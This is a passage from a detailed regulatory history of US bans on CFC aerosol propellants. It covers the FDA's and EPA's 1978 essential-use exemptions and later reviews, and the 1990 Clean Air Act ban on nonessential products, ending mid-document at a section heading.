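The FDA had already said in its 1977 rule on warning labels that CFCs were important for delivering metered doses in inhalation treatment of certain diseases. Ergotamine fit that category, while most of the other products were sprays for skin, teeth or equipment.

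### Sprays that had a substitute

The FDA refused the rest of the requests. Six of them were short, and the agency dealt with them briefly:

| Spray | Case made for the CFC | FDA's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Antiseptic lubricant for food-processing machines | Goes on more evenly and cleanly than by hand; no satisfactory substitute yet | Pumps, grease guns and metered liquid systems are available |
| Cortisone spray for the scalp | Penetrates and clears scalp lesions; doctors use it sparingly | No explanation of why a lotion or another propellant would not work |
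| Silicone spray for surgical instruments | No other propellant on the market meets the maker's needs | Lubricants and protective coatings do not have to be sprayed |
| Spray for checking dental occlusion, the way the upper and lower teeth meet | No suitable replacement for the propellant | Dentists can check this without a spray |
| Surgical scrub containing the antiseptic hexachlorophene | None beyond restating the proposed rule | No known reason to think the benefit depends on a CFC |
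| Benzoin spray, a skin protectant and antiseptic | A copy of the product's label | No argument on any of the conditions |

The silicone decision best shows how broadly the FDA understood the word "alternative". The agency refused an exemption even though it agreed that no other propellant might be available at the time. A company had to show both that it needed a CFC to make its spray and that users needed a spray.

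A manufacturer of a powdered wound dressing made a fuller argument but ran into the same difficulty. It said that only a CFC could propel the powder from an aerosol can. It conceded that other containers could dispense the powder, but said that the aerosol prevented contamination and covered the wound evenly.

The FDA responded that the manufacturer had not said which other propellants it had tried or why they had failed. A hand pump could deal with contamination, the agency said, if the company added an antibacterial preservative to the powder. An aerosol might well give a more even coating, but the manufacturer had not shown that particle size or the quantity of drug was critical.

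Particle size and dose control help to explain the whole list. In an inhaler, particle size determines how far the drug gets into the lungs, and a metering valve controls the dose. Four of the five listed uses depend on one or both. The wound powder, the cortisone spray and the dry shampoo may have benefited from a fine, even spray, but nobody had shown that they would fail without it.

The shampoo was an aerosol powder for people who could not wash their own hair, including hospital patients. Its maker argued that a blend of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had the right density to keep the starch particles evenly suspended after a gentle shake. The company submitted a 1971 survey in which registered nurses preferred the product, and said that losing it would lower patients' morale and might disrupt their treatment during a long illness. The FDA accepted that the shampoo might do some good, but the company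 had not ruled out suspending the starch in other solvents or delivering it with other propellants or hand pumps.

The menthol muscle spray, which still had no approved application, failed for a more basic reason. The FDA said it could not judge whether a benefit was essential until it knew that the product provided it. A drug maker therefore had to prove effectiveness before the three conditions mattered.

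### How cytology fixatives lost their exemption

The FDA had twice treated cytology fixatives, which preserve samples for cancer tests, as essential. In April 1977 it excused them from the ozone warning label, and in May it put them on the proposed list of exemptions.

When the FDA reconsidered the exemption, it found that a fixative works equally well however it reaches the slide, including from a pump bottle or a dropper. In the final rule, it refused a commenter's request to keep the exemption but promised to act quickly on any petition with new evidence.

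The FDA had reached opposite answers on the same product within ten months, although the conditions of its test had not changed. In the same preamble, it told the commenter on nonprescription medicines that the test should stay as proposed in May 1977.

The second answer looks right. Testing for cancer is valuable, and the FDA may have based its first decision on that value without asking what the propellant contributed to the test. The second condition guards against this mistake by requiring that the benefit depend on the CFC. The reversal also suggests that essential-use decisions depended heavily on how hard someone looked for a substitute.

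### Small quantities and convenience

The FDA ruled on 14 individual products in the preamble, accepting one and refusing 13. In nine of the refusals, including that of the dentists' hand lotion, it pointed to another propellant, form or method that the applicant had not ruled out. It refused the surgical scrub, the benzoin spray and the self-powered atomizer because the requests contained almost nothing to assess, and the menthol spray because nobody had proved that it worked. The FDA did not refuse any exemption on the grounds that the product would release too much CFC.

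Applicants nevertheless often argued that their products released little CFC. The makers of the shampoo and the wound powder both called their products' emissions insignificant, and the dermatologist said much the same about cortisone sprays. The FDA mostly left these claims unanswered, which follows from the structure of the test, since a small release satisfied only the third condition.

The argument also deserved little weight for a practical reason. Nearly every CFC spray released a small amount per person, including the deodorants and hair sprays that together made up most of the problem. If a small quantity had been enough for an exemption, each manufacturer could have called its own share negligible, and the ban would have covered hardly anything.

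The FDA also did not accept convenience alone as a reason for an exemption. It did not deny that a spray can might be a somewhat easier way to lubricate a food-processing machine, but it found no evidence of a substantial public benefit that other methods lacked. It told people who found the substitutes inconvenient that any convenience was small compared with the risks of continued emissions. The nurses' preference for dry shampoo showed that the product was pleasant to use, but not that the CFC was necessary.

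The ergotamine inhaler was also convenient and released very little CFC. It differed because its supporters had first explained why a person with migraine could not simply take the drug another way.

### How much the test left to judgment

The conditions are most precise about procedure. They specify who must prove the case and that a single strength does not qualify a product. The requirement that the benefit be unavailable without the CFC is also fairly exact, because the FDA could compare the product with others on sale and ask what the CFC added.

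"Technically feasible" is much looser. The rule did not specify whether the alternative had to be on sale already, or how much more it could cost. In the wound powder case, the FDA was willing to count a reformulated product in a pump as an alternative, although nobody had made one as far as the record shows. It did not discuss how long the change would take or whether the preservative would suit an open wound.

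The rule also did not specify whether the alternative had to contain the same drug. In *Chlorofluorocarbon Propellants in Self-Pressurized Containers; Determinations That Uses Are No Longer Essential* (1997), the FDA explained that, under its reading, another drug for the same illness could count as a feasible alternative. This made the test stricter, since a company had to compare its product with everything else a doctor might prescribe for that illness.

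On that reading, the exemption for contraceptive foams is hard to reconcile with the refusals, because other contraceptives in 1978 needed no propellant. A defender of the exemption could argue that women could buy some of the foams without a prescription and that an unplanned pregnancy is far more serious than unwashed hair. These are fair points about access and the importance of the benefit, but the FDA had not accepted such arguments from anyone without an explanation of why a substitute would not do.

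The word "substantial" mattered little in the FDA's 1978 decisions. The shampoo had already failed the test's requirement on alternatives, so the agency never had to decide whether better morale among hospital patients was a substantial health benefit. It also did not define "other public benefit", the broadest phrase in the test, and did not need to apply it because all five listed uses were medical.

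The rule set no threshold for a "significant" release and did not say whether to measure it per can, per patient, or in total. Supporters of ergotamine cited the size of the can, and the lidocaine commenter cited the amount for each patient. Either figure will look tiny for almost any product, so total sales give a fairer picture. The choice of measure would hardly matter for ergotamine, because even 10 million cans a year (an illustrative figure) would have released at most 70 metric tons of gas, or about one two-thousandth of the propellant released in the United States in 1977. It could have mattered a great deal for a popular shampoo in a full-sized can. In 1999 the FDA proposed asking whether releases were "cumulatively" significant, which addresses this weakness.

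The FDA assessed the release from a combination inhaler differently, by comparing overall emissions with and without the product. Boehringer Ingelheim had requested an exemption for a device containing two lung drugs, arguing that patients would use one inhaler instead of two. In *Chlorofluorocarbon Propellants in Self-Pressurized Containers; Addition to List of Essential Uses* (1995), the FDA accepted that the product might reduce emissions overall.

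The vaguest word in the test is "warranted". It required the FDA to weigh the harm to people who would lose a product against a very small increase in risk for everyone else, and the rule gave no method for doing so. The FDA did not rely on this part of the condition in any of its 1978 decisions on individual products. If a drug with no substitute had needed a large amount of CFC, the agency would have had to choose openly between the two groups.

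The first condition kept most of these questions from arising. An applicant could have predicted nearly every refusal by asking whether the active ingredient could reach its target without a spray. As a result, the decisions were fairly consistent, and the FDA rarely had to interpret the test's vaguer words.

### Trials of new drugs

A closed list creates a problem for products that have not been fully tested. To get its drug listed, a company had to show a substantial benefit, which for a new drug usually requires a clinical trial. But the ban would make it unlawful to supply the spray for the trial unless the use was already listed.

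The May 1977 proposal did not adequately provide for drugs still being tested. A commenter pointed out that, as worded, it would require companies to finish any test of whether a CFC drug was safe, effective or essential by 15 December 1978. After that date, a company would have to remove the CFC or prove that the use was essential, possibly while the trial meant to provide that proof was still under way.

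One company was testing an anesthetic spray for the windpipe and planned to petition for an exemption once it had the necessary information. It could not yet meet the full essential-use test, even if the drug was promising.

The commenter who raised the problem suggested that the FDA grant conditional approval. A company would receive an exemption by presenting its early data, and would keep it only if later trials showed that the drug was safe and effective. The FDA agreed that some uses might prove essential if companies had time to test them, but it chose only to permit the studies, without listing the drug.

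Under the final rule, a company with a CFC drug in trials had until 15 December 1978 to remove the CFC, petition for a full exemption, or petition for permission to continue the trial. A petition to continue a trial had to describe the product, explain why it used a CFC instead of another propellant or form of the drug, and state the benefit the company hoped to demonstrate. Companies could also use this kind of petition to start new trials after the deadline. The rule covered both human and animal drugs.

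The FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Essential Use Determinations* (1999) later called this a "lesser showing" than the full test. The main difference was that the company had to explain the expected benefit but did not have to prove it.

In the preamble, the FDA set limits on what it would allow. The use had to have a reasonable likelihood of proving essential, and the agency would not permit a trial in any of these cases:

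- the CFC served only for convenience
- patients could take the drug in another form
- the use was the same as, or similar to, one that the FDA had already found nonessential

These limits stopped companies from using a trial to keep a rejected product in circulation. They also applied much of the first condition before a trial could begin, so a company that could not rule out a swab or a tablet would have trouble getting permission, even if the trial might have shown that the spray worked better. The regulation itself required only the explanation and the expected benefit. The three limits appeared in the preamble, which a company had to read to learn how strictly the FDA meant to apply the regulation.

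EPA regulations eventually made the provision ineffective. By 1999, they did not let a company obtain CFCs for a drug trial until the FDA had put the use on its essential list, even if the FDA had permitted the trial. The FDA reported that no investigational use had ever been added to the list for this reason. Companies again needed a listing to run the tests required to get one, which was the problem the 1978 provision had tried to fix.

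## The EPA's exemptions for industry, aircraft, pesticides and the military

While the FDA's list was all medicines, the EPA's list of essential uses had more to do with factories, mines and airfields. The EPA published it on the same day, 17 March 1978, as section 762.21 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covered the sprays that fell under TSCA and had seven entries, ranging from a single abrasive to anything essential to the country's military preparedness:

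| Exempted use | What the product does |
|---|---|
| Mercaptan stench warning devices | Release a foul-smelling sulfur compound into a mine's air to tell miners to leave |
| Release agents for molds used to make plastic and elastomeric (rubber-like) materials | Coat the mold so that the finished part comes away cleanly |
| Flying-insect pesticides for nonresidential food-handling areas and for space spraying of aircraft | Kill insects in places such as restaurant kitchens, and in the air inside a plane |
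| Diamond-grit spray | Spreads fine diamond particles for grinding and polishing |
| Nonconsumer cleaner-solvents, lubricants and coatings for electrical or electronic equipment | Remove grease, dirt and solder residue, or lubricate and protect parts |
| Articles necessary for the safe maintenance and operation of aircraft | Clean, lubricate or coat aircraft parts, among other jobs |
| Uses essential to military preparedness | Whatever the EPA's administrator and the Secretary of Defense determined |

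The examples in the CPSC's May 1977 announcement did not include electrical equipment, aircraft or the military, which became the broadest entries on the final list.

The EPA explained its reasoning about particular products in a support document, *Essential Use Determinations—Revised*, not in the preamble to the rule. The general advantages of CFCs suggest why these uses were hard to convert. A mine may need its stench alarm because of a fire, so butane would be a poor propellant. Flammability would also matter around hot molds and restaurant stoves and in closed aircraft cabins. Makers of diamond-grit spray probably valued a fine, even mist. Electrical cleaners had to meet the most demanding requirements, because they had to dissolve grease near possible sparks and leave no residue.

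### How the EPA judged a request

In 1993 the EPA summarized the four criteria it had used in the support document:

1. whether alternative products were unavailable
2. the economic significance of the product, including the effects of taking it off the market
3. its environmental and health significance
4. the effects on the "quality of life" of losing the product or of using an alternative

To qualify as essential, a spray had to have no substitute and provide an important benefit to society. If an alternative existed, the EPA could reject the request without deciding whether the product was important.

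This is close to the first two conditions of the FDA's test. The EPA also considered the economic effects of removing a product, which the FDA's conditions did not mention. The FDA considered how much CFC a use would release, but none of the EPA's criteria covered this directly, unless the agency meant "environmental significance" to include it.

TSCA probably explains the economic criterion. When the EPA restricted a chemical under section 6 of that law, it had to publish a statement covering, among other things, the chemical's benefits, the availability of substitutes and the rule's economic consequences. The EPA named *Essential Use Determinations—Revised* as part of that statement, so the document helped to justify the ban legally as well as explaining the exemptions.

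The "quality of life" criterion is hard to reconcile with the others. It concerned how people would fare with an alternative, but a product was already ineligible for exemption if an alternative was available. These rules are consistent only if the EPA ignored substitutes that were much worse than the original. The criterion had no obvious effect on the list, since none of the seven entries seems to rest on comfort or convenience.

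### Pesticides

The EPA considered exemption requests for many kinds of product and named pesticides, military products, electrical and electronic sprays, and aviation products as the four most significant categories. It was strictest with pesticides and granted only a few exemptions.

The final entry exempted only sprays for flying insects, used either in food-handling areas outside the home or to spray the air in an aircraft. In food-handling areas, the exemption excluded total-release cans, which empty completely once set off, and cans with a metered valve, which release a measured puff at a time.

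The FDA had valued metering valves in inhalers, but the EPA treated them as a reason to deny an insecticide the exemption. Total-release cans and many metered dispensers can work unattended, so the EPA may have thought a restaurant could replace them with other equipment more easily than it could replace a hand-held spray.

Insect sprays for the home got no exemption. The EPA's October 1978 press release made this unclear by listing "insecticides" among its examples of exempt sprays without mentioning any of the limits on that exemption.

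The EPA was well placed to draw such fine distinctions for pesticides because it already registered them product by product and had been pressing their makers to drop CFCs since October 1976. It could have used the pesticide law for the ban, but it formally found that using TSCA was in the public interest. Insecticides therefore went through the same review as industrial sprays, even though the EPA knew much more about them.

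### Electrical and electronic equipment

The entry for electrical and electronic equipment covered cleaner-solvents, lubricants and coatings, provided they were "nonconsumer" articles. The EPA defined an article as nonconsumer if TSCA covered it and it was not a "consumer product" under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a term that broadly means something sold for use in the home, at school or in recreation. A radio factory could therefore buy a circuit-board cleaner with a CFC propellant, but no company could fill the same can for sale to radio hobbyists.

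Within those limits the exemption covered every product, so no manufacturer had to show that its own cleaner lacked a substitute. The EPA reasoned that most products in the category were important for public safety and welfare, and that it did not yet have the information to identify the nonessential ones. By writing "most", the EPA accepted that it was probably exempting some sprays that would have failed its own criteria.

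### Aircraft

The EPA exempted aviation products for the same two reasons but defined them differently, as articles "necessary for safe maintenance and operation of aircraft," without specifying any type of product. Presumably a lubricant for landing gear would qualify and a polish for cabin trim would not. The rule did not state who would decide whether a product qualified. The company filling the can must have judged first, and the EPA could dispute its judgment only later, by enforcing the ban.

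The word "necessary" in the EPA's aviation exemption applied to the article, not to its propellant. A cleaner for brake parts may be necessary for safe flight even if a pump bottle would dispense it just as well. The FDA had dropped cytology fixatives from its list after assessing what the CFC contributed, but the EPA's exemption did not require that assessment for each aviation product.

Insect sprays for aircraft had to be listed in the pesticide entry, presumably because killing mosquitoes in the cabin isn't necessary for flight.

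### The agreement with the Department of Defense

The military exemption covered uses that the EPA's administrator and the Secretary of Defense determined to be "essential to the military preparedness of the United States". It did not name any products.

The EPA and the Department of Defense set the terms of the military exemption in a public memorandum of understanding. The department could use only the CFC sprays it needed to maintain military preparedness, and it agreed to switch to alternatives where they existed. This resembles the EPA's test for everyone else, except that the department would have been judging its own supplies.

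Under this arrangement, the Air Force could drop a CFC spray if it found a substitute, without anyone amending a regulation. But the two officials could apparently add a use just as easily, because the rule did not require them to publish a notice, consider a petition or take comments from outsiders. The regulation also did not specify which sprays the exemption covered.

The joint decision formally gave the EPA a veto, but the agency seems unlikely to have used it often against the Secretary of Defense on a question of military need.

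### Named products and whole categories

The narrow exemptions took more work to write but were easier to enforce. An inspector can tell whether a spray contains diamond grit, but deciding whether a cleaner is necessary for safe flight requires an engineer's judgment. Whether a lubricant is a consumer product depends on who is meant to buy it.

Broad exemptions also favored new products in the industries they covered. A company could put a new contact cleaner for telephone exchanges in a CFC can without asking the EPA, but a company with a new spray for printing presses would have needed a change in the rule, even if it had a better case for using a CFC. The FDA had also exempted classes of product, such as steroid inhalers, but each new inhaler still needed approval as a drug, a second check that contact cleaners did not face.

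The two agencies also responded in opposite ways to missing information. The FDA refused exemptions when applicants had not ruled out a substitute, as with the lidocaine spray. The EPA did not know which electrical and aviation sprays had substitutes, so it exempted all of them. The EPA's approach shifted the burden of proof from the companies to the agency and gave companies a reason not to report substitutes, since doing so could only lead to losing their exemption.

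The EPA's choice is easy to defend as a temporary measure. Wrongly refusing an exemption could have grounded aircraft or stopped a production line, while wrongly granting one would probably have released only a little more propellant, since personal and household sprays had given off nearly 90 percent of it in 1973. The argument is much weaker for an indefinite exemption, because the EPA could have collected the missing information over time.

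### The least burdensome requirement

TSCA gave the EPA a legal reason to be generous, because section 6 required it to choose the least burdensome restrictions that would protect people adequately. The agency named three steps it had taken to reduce the burden:

- It postponed any finding of unreasonable risk from nonpropellant uses until it had studied them further.
- It exempted certain essential uses, including the electrical and aviation categories.
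- It set the manufacturing ban to begin 18 months after the proposal, when it could have chosen an earlier date.

The exemptions were meant to keep the cost of the ban within the CFC industry. The EPA expected the two agencies' rules to significantly affect CFC producers and the companies that filled cans, but thought distributors could switch to other products at little cost. Industrial customers might have to adjust their products or processes, but the EPA expected the exemptions to prevent major harm to industrial production outside the CFC industry. It did not expect the ban to hold back technical innovation.

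The lead time was a little shorter than the EPA claimed, because the manufacturing ban began only 17 months after the proposal. A company that waited for the final rule had seven months to stop making CFCs for propellant use, or nine months to stop filling cans. Still, the EPA could fairly count the months before the final rule, because the dates did not change.

The delay on nonpropellant uses is harder to justify as a way of reducing the burden. It left refrigerants, solvents and foam-blowing gases unregulated, and these probably accounted for about half of American emissions by 1977. In the same preamble, the EPA acknowledged that its rule and the FDA's might not fully protect the ozone layer. Its case for the limited ban therefore relied heavily on the second phase, which was meant to address the other uses.

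### What companies had to report

In a companion rule, part 712 of Title 40, the EPA required annual reports from CFC manufacturers and filling companies. Importers counted as manufacturers. A manufacturer sent one report for all its plants, stating its sales to propellant customers and its total production for all uses.

A filling company filed a separate report for each plant, which the plant's highest official had to sign. The report listed the plant's gas purchases by supplier. It also listed the gas used, with one line for each entry in section 762.21, one for food, drug, cosmetic and device sprays together, and one for any other use, which the company had to explain. This let the EPA compare a manufacturer's gas sales to a plant with the plant's purchases.

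Companies that filled only FDA-regulated sprays did not have to report, nor did CFC manufacturers whose customers bought no CFCs for use as propellants. Fillers and manufacturers that did report could ask the EPA to keep their figures confidential. The EPA decided not to require fillers to name their customers.

This left the EPA with little information for checking the broad exemptions. It might learn that a plant had put 200,000 pounds of CFCs into electrical sprays (an illustrative figure), but not which sprays they were or whether factories or households bought them. From the totals, the EPA could tell which exemptions used the most gas and so deserved attention first, but not whether any of the products had a substitute, which it needed to know to narrow an exemption.

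The first reports, covering the period from the start of the ban to the end of 1979, were due by 31 March 1980. In October 1978 the EPA expected to decide on its next controls sometime in 1979. On that schedule, it would have decided before any of the reports arrived.

### The promised review and the end of part 762

In March 1978 the EPA promised to reevaluate all the essential uses during the second phase of its work on CFCs, and to examine electrical and aviation products in depth. The second phase also covered refrigerants, solvents and foam-blowing gases, and the three agencies had held a public meeting on it that February. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the EPA to report by August 1979 on what further controls were needed to protect the ozone layer, and to propose regulations at that time.

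No second-phase rule seems to have followed. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* goes directly from the spray-can ban to September 1987, when the United States signed the Montreal Protocol. The history in EPA's 1993 rule has the same gap. According to that history, CFC use in refrigeration, foam and solvents grew significantly after the ban, and by 1985 total US use had passed its pre-1974 level. The agency still cited the 1978 support document as the basis for the spray exemptions.

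The EPA's own histories include no revised list of exemptions, so the electrical and aviation categories apparently stayed as broad as they were in 1978. Agency staff may have reexamined some exemptions without publishing a rule.

The kind of research the review needed appeared about 12 years after the ban, in a paper from an EPA engineering laboratory. *Reduction of CFC usage in US exempted and excluded aerosols* estimated that sprays exempt from the ban or outside its definition still used about 25.5 million pounds of CFCs a year. Propellants already on the market could have replaced about 40 percent of that, or roughly 10 million pounds. In seven product categories, companies had to wait for new chemicals before they could replace all the CFC, although some could use less in the meantime.

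The 40 percent figure suggests a review would have found something to cut. It does not show how much the EPA could have cut in 1979, because some substitutes may not have been ready then. The total also includes sprays that the EPA's list never covered, such as those the narrow definition of a propellant left out.

The EPA later returned to these products under a 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act, in which Congress banned nonessential products that release CFCs. The new ban had its own exceptions, and the eCFR still lists those for electrical, aircraft-maintenance and mold-release sprays.

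The EPA removed part 762 from the Code of Federal Regulations on 19 June 1995, as part of a review of all federal regulations that the president had ordered that March. The agency explained in *Chemical Substances; Deletion of Certain Chemical Regulations* (1995) that the Clean Air Act ban had superseded the old one. It did not ask for public comment, because it considered the change a correction with no legal effect. Companies that had broken the rule while it was in force could still be prosecuted.

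The annual reporting requirement, which had expired in 1982, apparently disappeared at the same time. In the 1995 notice, the EPA described annual reports as belonging to part 762, so it must have moved the requirement there at some point. Part 712 by then contained a different rule on chemical data.

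## Sprays still sold with CFCs after 1978, and the 1990 law against them

In the late 1980s American companies were still putting about 10,000 metric tons of CFCs a year into spray cans, apparently all of it legally. The FDA or the EPA had listed some of these sprays as essential. The 1978 rules did not cover the rest, because the CFC in them was a solvent, an active ingredient or the entire contents of the can. Congress addressed both groups in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which created the nonessential products ban that eventually replaced the EPA's 1978 rule.

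### How far CFC use in sprays fell

The 1978 ban cut the use of CFCs in American sprays by about 95 percent, according to the EPA's rule of January 1993, and eliminated nearly half of the country's total CFC consumption. The 95 percent figure holds only if the reduction is measured from the 1973 peak. American sprays released about 232,000 metric tons of propellant in 1973 and 136,000 in 1977, before either agency's deadlines. For the late 1980s, the EPA gives 9,870 metric tons and *Reduction of CFC usage in US exempted and excluded aerosols* gives 11,600. Those amounts are 4 to 5 percent of the 1973 total but 7 to 9 percent of the 1977 total.

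On these figures, a little over two-fifths of the decline came before the ban took effect. Some of that early decline was still due to the ban, which manufacturers had expected since late 1976. The ban also stopped companies from returning to CFCs once public worry about ozone faded, though how many would have done so is unknown.

Other countries were slower to remove CFCs from sprays. Sprays worldwide used 300,000 metric tons of CFCs in 1986, or 27 percent of all CFC use, and the United States accounted for only about 3 percent of that amount. In 1973, American sprays alone had released more than three-quarters as much as the 1986 world total for sprays. But by 1985, growth in other uses had canceled out the American reduction, and the country accounted for 29 percent of world CFC consumption.

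### Jobs, pumps and prices

The agencies had forecast about 1,700 lost jobs, a possible temporary shortage of spray pumps, and savings for shoppers. These forecasts are harder to check than the fall in CFC use. The EPA's 1993 account of the ban gives no figure for jobs lost, filling companies closed or prices paid.

There is some evidence on the supply of pumps. In its 1978 preamble, the FDA observed that nobody had reported shops running short of nonaerosol products, although sales of CFC propellants had already dropped by 40 percent. Several companies told the agency they had switched easily. These reports came before the deadlines, so they show only that pump makers could keep up with a gradual change. Any shortage that followed had ended by 1993, when the EPA listed finger pumps and trigger pumps among the substitutes already on the market.

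The price forecast is plausible but unproven. Propane and butane, which cost less than CFCs, became the most common replacement gases, but companies may not have passed the saving on to shoppers. The FDA accepted a commenter's claim that a spray can takes 2 to 10 times as much energy to produce as a nonaerosol alternative, so the switch to sticks and pumps probably saved energy as well.

### The hazards of the substitutes

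Trade associations had warned the FDA that hydrocarbons could catch fire and might not spray as well as CFCs. The FDA answered that its rule dealt only with the effect of CFCs on ozone, and that manufacturers were responsible for showing that new products were safe. It would not leave a harmful product on sale just because the risks of its replacements were not fully known. But it also admitted that its legal powers over cosmetics needed strengthening. Cosmetics made up much of the market, so this weakened its assurance that manufacturers would have to show their products were safe.

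The warning about fire was sound. POGO's *Aerosols Give Big Business and Public Big Boom* (1994), from a group that investigates the federal government, complained that extremely flammable gases had replaced CFCs without enough effort to warn the public. In 1993, the EPA had acknowledged that manufacturers and consumers needed to take special precautions with hydrocarbons, such as good ventilation. Hydrocarbons also contribute to smog. The EPA still judged that people could use them safely, and it did not think the danger justified keeping CFCs.

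Adding the solvent methylene chloride made hydrocarbon sprays less flammable, but the FDA noted in 1978 that it had caused mutations in laboratory tests and had changed rat embryo cells in a way associated with cancer. Dow Chemical and the National Cancer Institute were then testing whether it caused cancer in animals. By 1993 the EPA classified it as a probable human carcinogen but still counted it among the available substitutes for CFC solvents in sprays. In a later list of accepted substitutes, the EPA advised companies to use methylene chloride and similar chlorinated solvents only where a product absolutely must not burn.

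The two HCFCs that had caused mutations in bacteria, HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b, also reached the market. Makers of string confetti, the foam that children spray at parties, replaced their CFC with hydrocarbons, then switched to HCFC-22 because the hydrocarbons were a fire risk. Several makers of noise horns had switched to HCFC-22 by September 1989. Congress then banned HCFCs from most sprays starting in 1994 because they also destroy ozone, although HCFC-22 does about one-twentieth as much damage as the same weight of CFC-12.

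Fire risk still limits the choice of propellant. EPA's *Transitioning to Low GWP Alternatives in Aerosols* (2016) noted that flammability might keep some technical users from adopting dimethyl ether, a propellant long common in consumer sprays. It also listed pumps, rollers, brushes and wipes that had replaced sprays since the mid-1990s.

### What the 1978 definition left on sale

The EPA's 1978 rule covered a CFC only if it expelled some other material from the can. The agency's 1993 rule shows how much that left out:

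| Product | What the CFC did | What the EPA recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Noise horns for boats, sports events and alarms | Made the noise as it escaped; nothing else in the can | One large maker still used CFC-12, but only in its smallest can, of 2.1 ounces |
| String confetti | Turned plastic resin into foam and pushed it out | No company known to be still using CFCs |
| Dusters and freeze sprays | Blew away dust or chilled a surface; nothing else in the can | Uses included finding faults in electronics and removing chewing gum |
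| Cleaning fluids for electronic and photographic equipment | Dissolved grease, or blew off dust | About 3,000 metric tons of CFCs in 1988, including bottled liquids and wipes |
| Document preservation sprays | Carried acid-neutralizing chemicals into paper | Less than 10,000 pounds a year |

Tire inflators, pressurized drain openers, bandage adhesives and cans of polyurethane foam also stayed legal.

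Horns and dusters fell outside the 1978 ban for the same reason as the pure CFC muscle sprays that the FDA had considered that year. String confetti is a less obvious case, because the gas expelled a different material. The EPA explained that the ban had not applied because the CFC-12 was also an active ingredient, and so did not serve exclusively as a propellant.

The FDA had rejected the same argument from the maker of the menthol muscle spray because the agency's definition, unlike the EPA's, expressly covered gases that served only partly as propellants. As a result, a company could still sell CFC-12 for spraying foam at party guests after the menthol spray had become illegal.

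### What Congress banned in 1990

The Clean Air Act amendments, signed on 15 November 1990, divided ozone-depleting chemicals into two classes. Class I contained the most damaging, including CFCs and the halons used in fire extinguishers, and Class II contained the HCFCs. Section 610 banned the sale of nonessential products that release these chemicals.

Congress named two groups of Class I products itself:

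- plastic party streamers and noise horns propelled by CFCs
- cleaning fluids containing CFCs for noncommercial electronic and photographic equipment

The 1990 law required the EPA to identify and ban other nonessential products that released CFCs. The agency had to consider a product's purpose or intended use, the technological availability of substitutes for the product and the chemical, safety, health, and "other relevant factors". Releases in the factory counted, so the law covered foam cushions as well as spray cans. It did not apply to medical products that the FDA listed as essential.

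The products named in the law were odd choices. String confetti was the only product the EPA could find that matched the words "plastic party streamers", and its makers had already stopped using CFCs. Noise horns had a serious use, since many boaters carried them to meet Coast Guard safety rules. Congress evidently banned the horns because HCFC-22 worked just as well in them. The 2.1-ounce can still held CFC-12 only because the Department of Transportation had not approved a can that small for HCFC-22, which has a different pressure.

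Congress itself chose which HCFC products to ban, rather than leaving the choice to the EPA. From 1 January 1994, the law prohibited the sale of "any aerosol product or other pressurized dispenser" containing an HCFC. The EPA could grant an exception only if fire risk or worker safety made the product essential and the only alternative was a Class I chemical that a company could still legally use.

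### From propellant to pressurized dispenser

The EPA's rule of January 1993 banned any aerosol product or other pressurized dispenser that contained a CFC, unless it was on a list of exceptions. The EPA took the phrase "aerosol product or other pressurized dispenser" from Congress, which had used it for HCFCs. The ban no longer depended on whether the gas pushed, dissolved, chilled or made a noise, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by arguing that its CFC was not a propellant.

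Without the wider wording, the law would have prohibited a duster filled with HCFC-22 from January 1994 but allowed one filled with the far more damaging CFC-12. One commenter called this an unacceptable loophole. Others argued that no company would return to CFCs, because the tax and the shrinking supply had made them too expensive. The EPA agreed that most companies were unlikely to do so, but thought there could be enough exceptions to justify a ban.

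One commenter pointed out that the new phrase could be read to cover the pressurized containers in which companies distribute materials for use in other products. The EPA agreed that the phrase needed clarifying, and added that applying it to small cans of refrigerant would be devastating for the air-conditioning industry. It explained that the rule did not cover bulk containers, which it defined as those whose contents a user must transfer to another container or piece of equipment before they can serve their purpose. Intended use therefore still mattered in some cases, because a motorist could buy a 12-ounce can of CFC-12 to recharge a car's air conditioner, but an identical can sold for blowing dust off a keyboard was banned.

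The spray ban also left out cans of polyurethane foam, which builders use to seal gaps around pipes and windows, because the EPA treated them as foam products, as the tax authorities did. The EPA had evidence that CFCs in these cans might be nonessential, but it had not proposed banning them and thought it wrong to add new products to the final rule.

### How the EPA weighed the criteria

Section 610 did not rank the factors or set a minimum for any of them. The EPA considered all of them for each category and allowed any one to be decisive. The law did not mention costs, but the EPA treated them as one of the other relevant factors.

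Several commenters argued that Congress had meant to ban only frivolous products. One relied on a rule of legal interpretation under which general words that follow a list cover only things similar to those on the list. The EPA answered that party streamers were the only frivolous item Congress had named. This answer is strong because the list also included safety horns for boats, which are hardly trivial.

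The 1993 rule usefully distinguishes a nonessential product from a nonessential use of a chemical in a product. A mattress is useful, but using a CFC to make one is not essential if other gases can foam the plastic. The FDA had reasoned the same way when it removed cytology fixatives from its 1978 list. A product's importance therefore did not protect it from the ban if its makers could replace the CFC.

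One commenter argued that the EPA could ban an extremely important product only if there were substitutes for both the product and the chemical, because the law joined the two with "and." The EPA replied that a substitute for either one was enough. The wording gives the commenter some support, but the law only told the agency to consider the availability of substitutes and did not require it to find both kinds.

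In judging whether substitutes were available, the EPA counted those that companies could make but did not yet sell, though it gave more weight to those already on sale. If the great majority of manufacturers in a sector had stopped using CFCs, the agency took this as evidence that the remaining use was nonessential. Such evidence had been scarce in 1978, when the agencies relied heavily on what each applicant told them about propellants it had tried.

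The 1978 rules banned every propellant use that an agency had not found essential. Section 610 of the 1990 law formally reversed this burden of proof by requiring the EPA to find a product nonessential before adding it to the ban. The EPA's definition of "product" largely undid the change. It included any item "or category of items" that performs a function, so a single finding could cover all pressurized dispensers with CFCs. Companies that wanted an exception then had to explain why no substitute would work for them, much as they had in 1978.

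Commenters objected that banning whole categories included products nobody had examined individually. The EPA replied that ozone-depleting chemicals had hundreds of thousands of uses, that the deadline was short, and that Congress had itself banned HCFC products by category. The approach also suited spray cans because the EPA had been studying CFC substitutes for them since the 1970s.

The EPA left refrigeration and air conditioning (about 32 percent of Class I use in 1987, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone) and most solvent uses (about 22 percent) out of its rule because it could not establish in time that substitutes were available. It also saw little to gain from a broader rule. Governments had agreed in November 1992 to end CFC production by 1996, so a ban starting in 1994 would matter for only two years.

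### Old stock and proof of business use

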